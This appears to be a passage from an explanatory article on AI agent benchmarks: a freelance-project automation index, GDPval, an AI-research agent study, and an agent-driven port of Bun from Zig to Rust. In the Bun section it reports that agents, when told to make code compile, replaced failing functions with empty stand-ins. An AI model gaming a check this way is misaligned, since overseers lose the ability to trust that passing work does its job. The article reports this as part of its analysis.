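| Agreement between graders | 71% | 94.4% |
| Best result at launch | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% wins or ties | Manus, 2.5% accepted |

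Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. They found that a deliverable, especially in design, could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked evaluators for an overall verdict instead. This lets evaluators enforce requirements that the brief doesn't state, but the verdict then depends on their idea of a reasonable client.

The index's higher agreement figure doesn't mean its graders were more reliable. Graders who reject nearly everything agree most of the time, even if they choose at random. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. The index's evaluators can't have been choosing at random, though, because a majority of three would then have accepted fewer than 0.3% of projects. When they judged which of two AI deliverables was better, with ties allowed, they agreed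 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

At launch, the six agents' automation rates ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%, or two to six projects, so the ranking depended on one or two projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so its successes came mostly on cheaper jobs.

### How 47.6% and 2.5% can both be right

Both benchmarks tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and all three scored 2.1% or less on the index, so the gap isn't due to one benchmark testing better models.

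The type of work probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Many projects in the index require 3D models, animation or edited audio, and an agent has to look at or listen to the result to know whether it worked. GDPval includes some video and design files but covers a much wider range of office jobs. The few successes on the index at launch included report writing, charts for web pages, logos and sound editing. Mazeika and colleagues think GDPval shows that models could help with many tasks, but not that they can finish whole projects.

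Project length explains less of the agents' failures than the hours in the table suggest. Later results from the index show that agents' success rates don't fall as projects take humans longer, and may rise slightly. Agents still can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person a long time.

An expert comparing two reports has to prefer one or call a tie, even if both have faults, and can choose the one with better analysis despite a badly formatted page. A client can reject the same report because of that page. GPT-5's results on GDPval suggest that comparisons can be lenient. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. A new prompt removed all the squares and cut the PowerPoint figure to 64%, but GPT-5's win rate rose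 by only 5 percentage points.

The contrast is imperfect because the index also measures whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does. A client might have accepted some work that failed this comparison. Separating the effect of the grading question from the effect of the tasks would require grading one set of deliverables both ways.

An acceptance test is also hard on projects with many parts, because one missing or corrupted file can be enough for a client to reject the whole delivery. Mazeika and colleagues grouped the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations and found the following problems:

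| Problem | Deliverables affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a deliverable can have several problems. Between 36% and 53% of deliverables were incomplete or had broken files. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In other projects, a house's appearance changed from one 3D view to the next. Spotting faults like these doesn't take professional taste, and an agent could catch many of them by checking its own files.

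### The index in 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher scores for newer models:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder reported a slightly higher 16.1% for the best agent. With 240 projects, sampling error alone means Fable 5's rate could be from about 12% to 21%.

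Some of the rise since launch comes from a better setup. Agents now have up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. The scores therefore reflect a model together with its tools and budget. They are reasonable for predicting what a company could get from these agents, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

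The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. It tuned the judge to match human acceptance rates on earlier models, then applied it to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as the human evaluators did. If the human evaluators were right, at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects the judge accepted should have been rejected. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did.

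In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

Neither benchmark tests every part of the job. The index excludes work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and GDPval puts all the necessary context in the request. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to come with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a whole profession can be automated.

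### Two research questions and two rejections

Research often has no brief to check the work against, because the researcher must first decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions best, reviewed the agent's results as if for the conference.

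Sending AI-written papers to ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to powerful processors for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. They did all the engineering themselves, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran them. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

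The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The first was about the personas that language models adopt. The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. For the second, the agent had to design a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. It tried six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

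An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, raising many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than trying a different approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, even though the agents worked for several days and a program can check the nine-page limit. NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for that alone.

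Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such an agent would succeed. At 95% confidence, they are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 78%. They are a bit more informative than that because both papers fell far short of the standard. Kirgis and colleagues also saw much the same failures when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the second question with different software. This helps rule out a faulty setup as the cause, but it doesn't show how agents do on other research because the question was the same.

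The reviewers weren't neutral either. They knew an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach to the question, and co-wrote the study. The core team also says it is known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. The page limit and the AI reviews don't depend on these views, although an AI reviewer that was never given a good paper may reject everything.

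The evidence on engineering is easier to interpret, because two successes are enough to show that an agent can do the engineering. On research judgement, the study describes in detail how two projects failed, which is useful for designing the next test. It doesn't cover Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in this kind of research.

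### Half a million lines in 11 days

A single success can also be strong evidence if it's large enough and the checker is good. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

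Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it, so he had never considered it realistic. In May 2026, he did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Fable 5, using about 50 automated workflows:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
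2. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.
3. For each file, one Claude agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once.
4. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

A program of this size has thousands of parts that have to work together, so nobody could produce a working one just by retrying until it worked or choosing an example that happens to suit the model, as they could with a short demonstration. Bun's tests are also an unusually strong check. They existed before the agents started, and they were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux, there were more than 60,000 tests with over a million individual checks. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

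The old program also served as a nearly complete specification. If the agents were unsure what the Rust version should do, they could look at the Zig code. For the two research questions, they had no such reference and no way to confirm that they had found the answer. That difference, as much as the newer model, may explain why one project succeeded and the others failed.

Because the agents kept working until the tests passed, the passing suite is weak evidence about behaviour it doesn't cover. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards, and says the team has fixed them all. In one, a safety check in the Zig code also added a file to a list. Rust removes the equivalent check from the finished program, which also removed the step that added the file, but the version developers use for testing worked normally. In another, an agent had left a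 temporary number in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects hit.

Daily use is the one test of the port that the agents couldn't work towards. According to Sumner, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison found evidence that Claude Code was using the Rust version. His own copy contained Bun 1.4.0, when the latest full release was still 1.3.14 and the public could get the Rust version of Bun itself only as a preview.

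Most of the other evidence comes from Sumner, who isn't neutral because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He supplied both the estimate of a year's work and the cost, about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

He had also written the original program, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the agents interfered with one another's files. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which would have compiled without doing the functions' job. He then told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. A company without Bun's tests, or without an engineer who could spot these problems, shouldn't expect the same result.

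One port also doesn't give a success rate. Sumner describes the false starts within this project, but doesn't say whether anyone at Anthropic had tried other large ports that failed. He made the attempt public before he had committed to it. devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports that he posted on 9 May that there was "a very high chance" all the code would be thrown out. But 99.8% of the tests were passing by then, so he still might not have disclosed an attempt that failed early.
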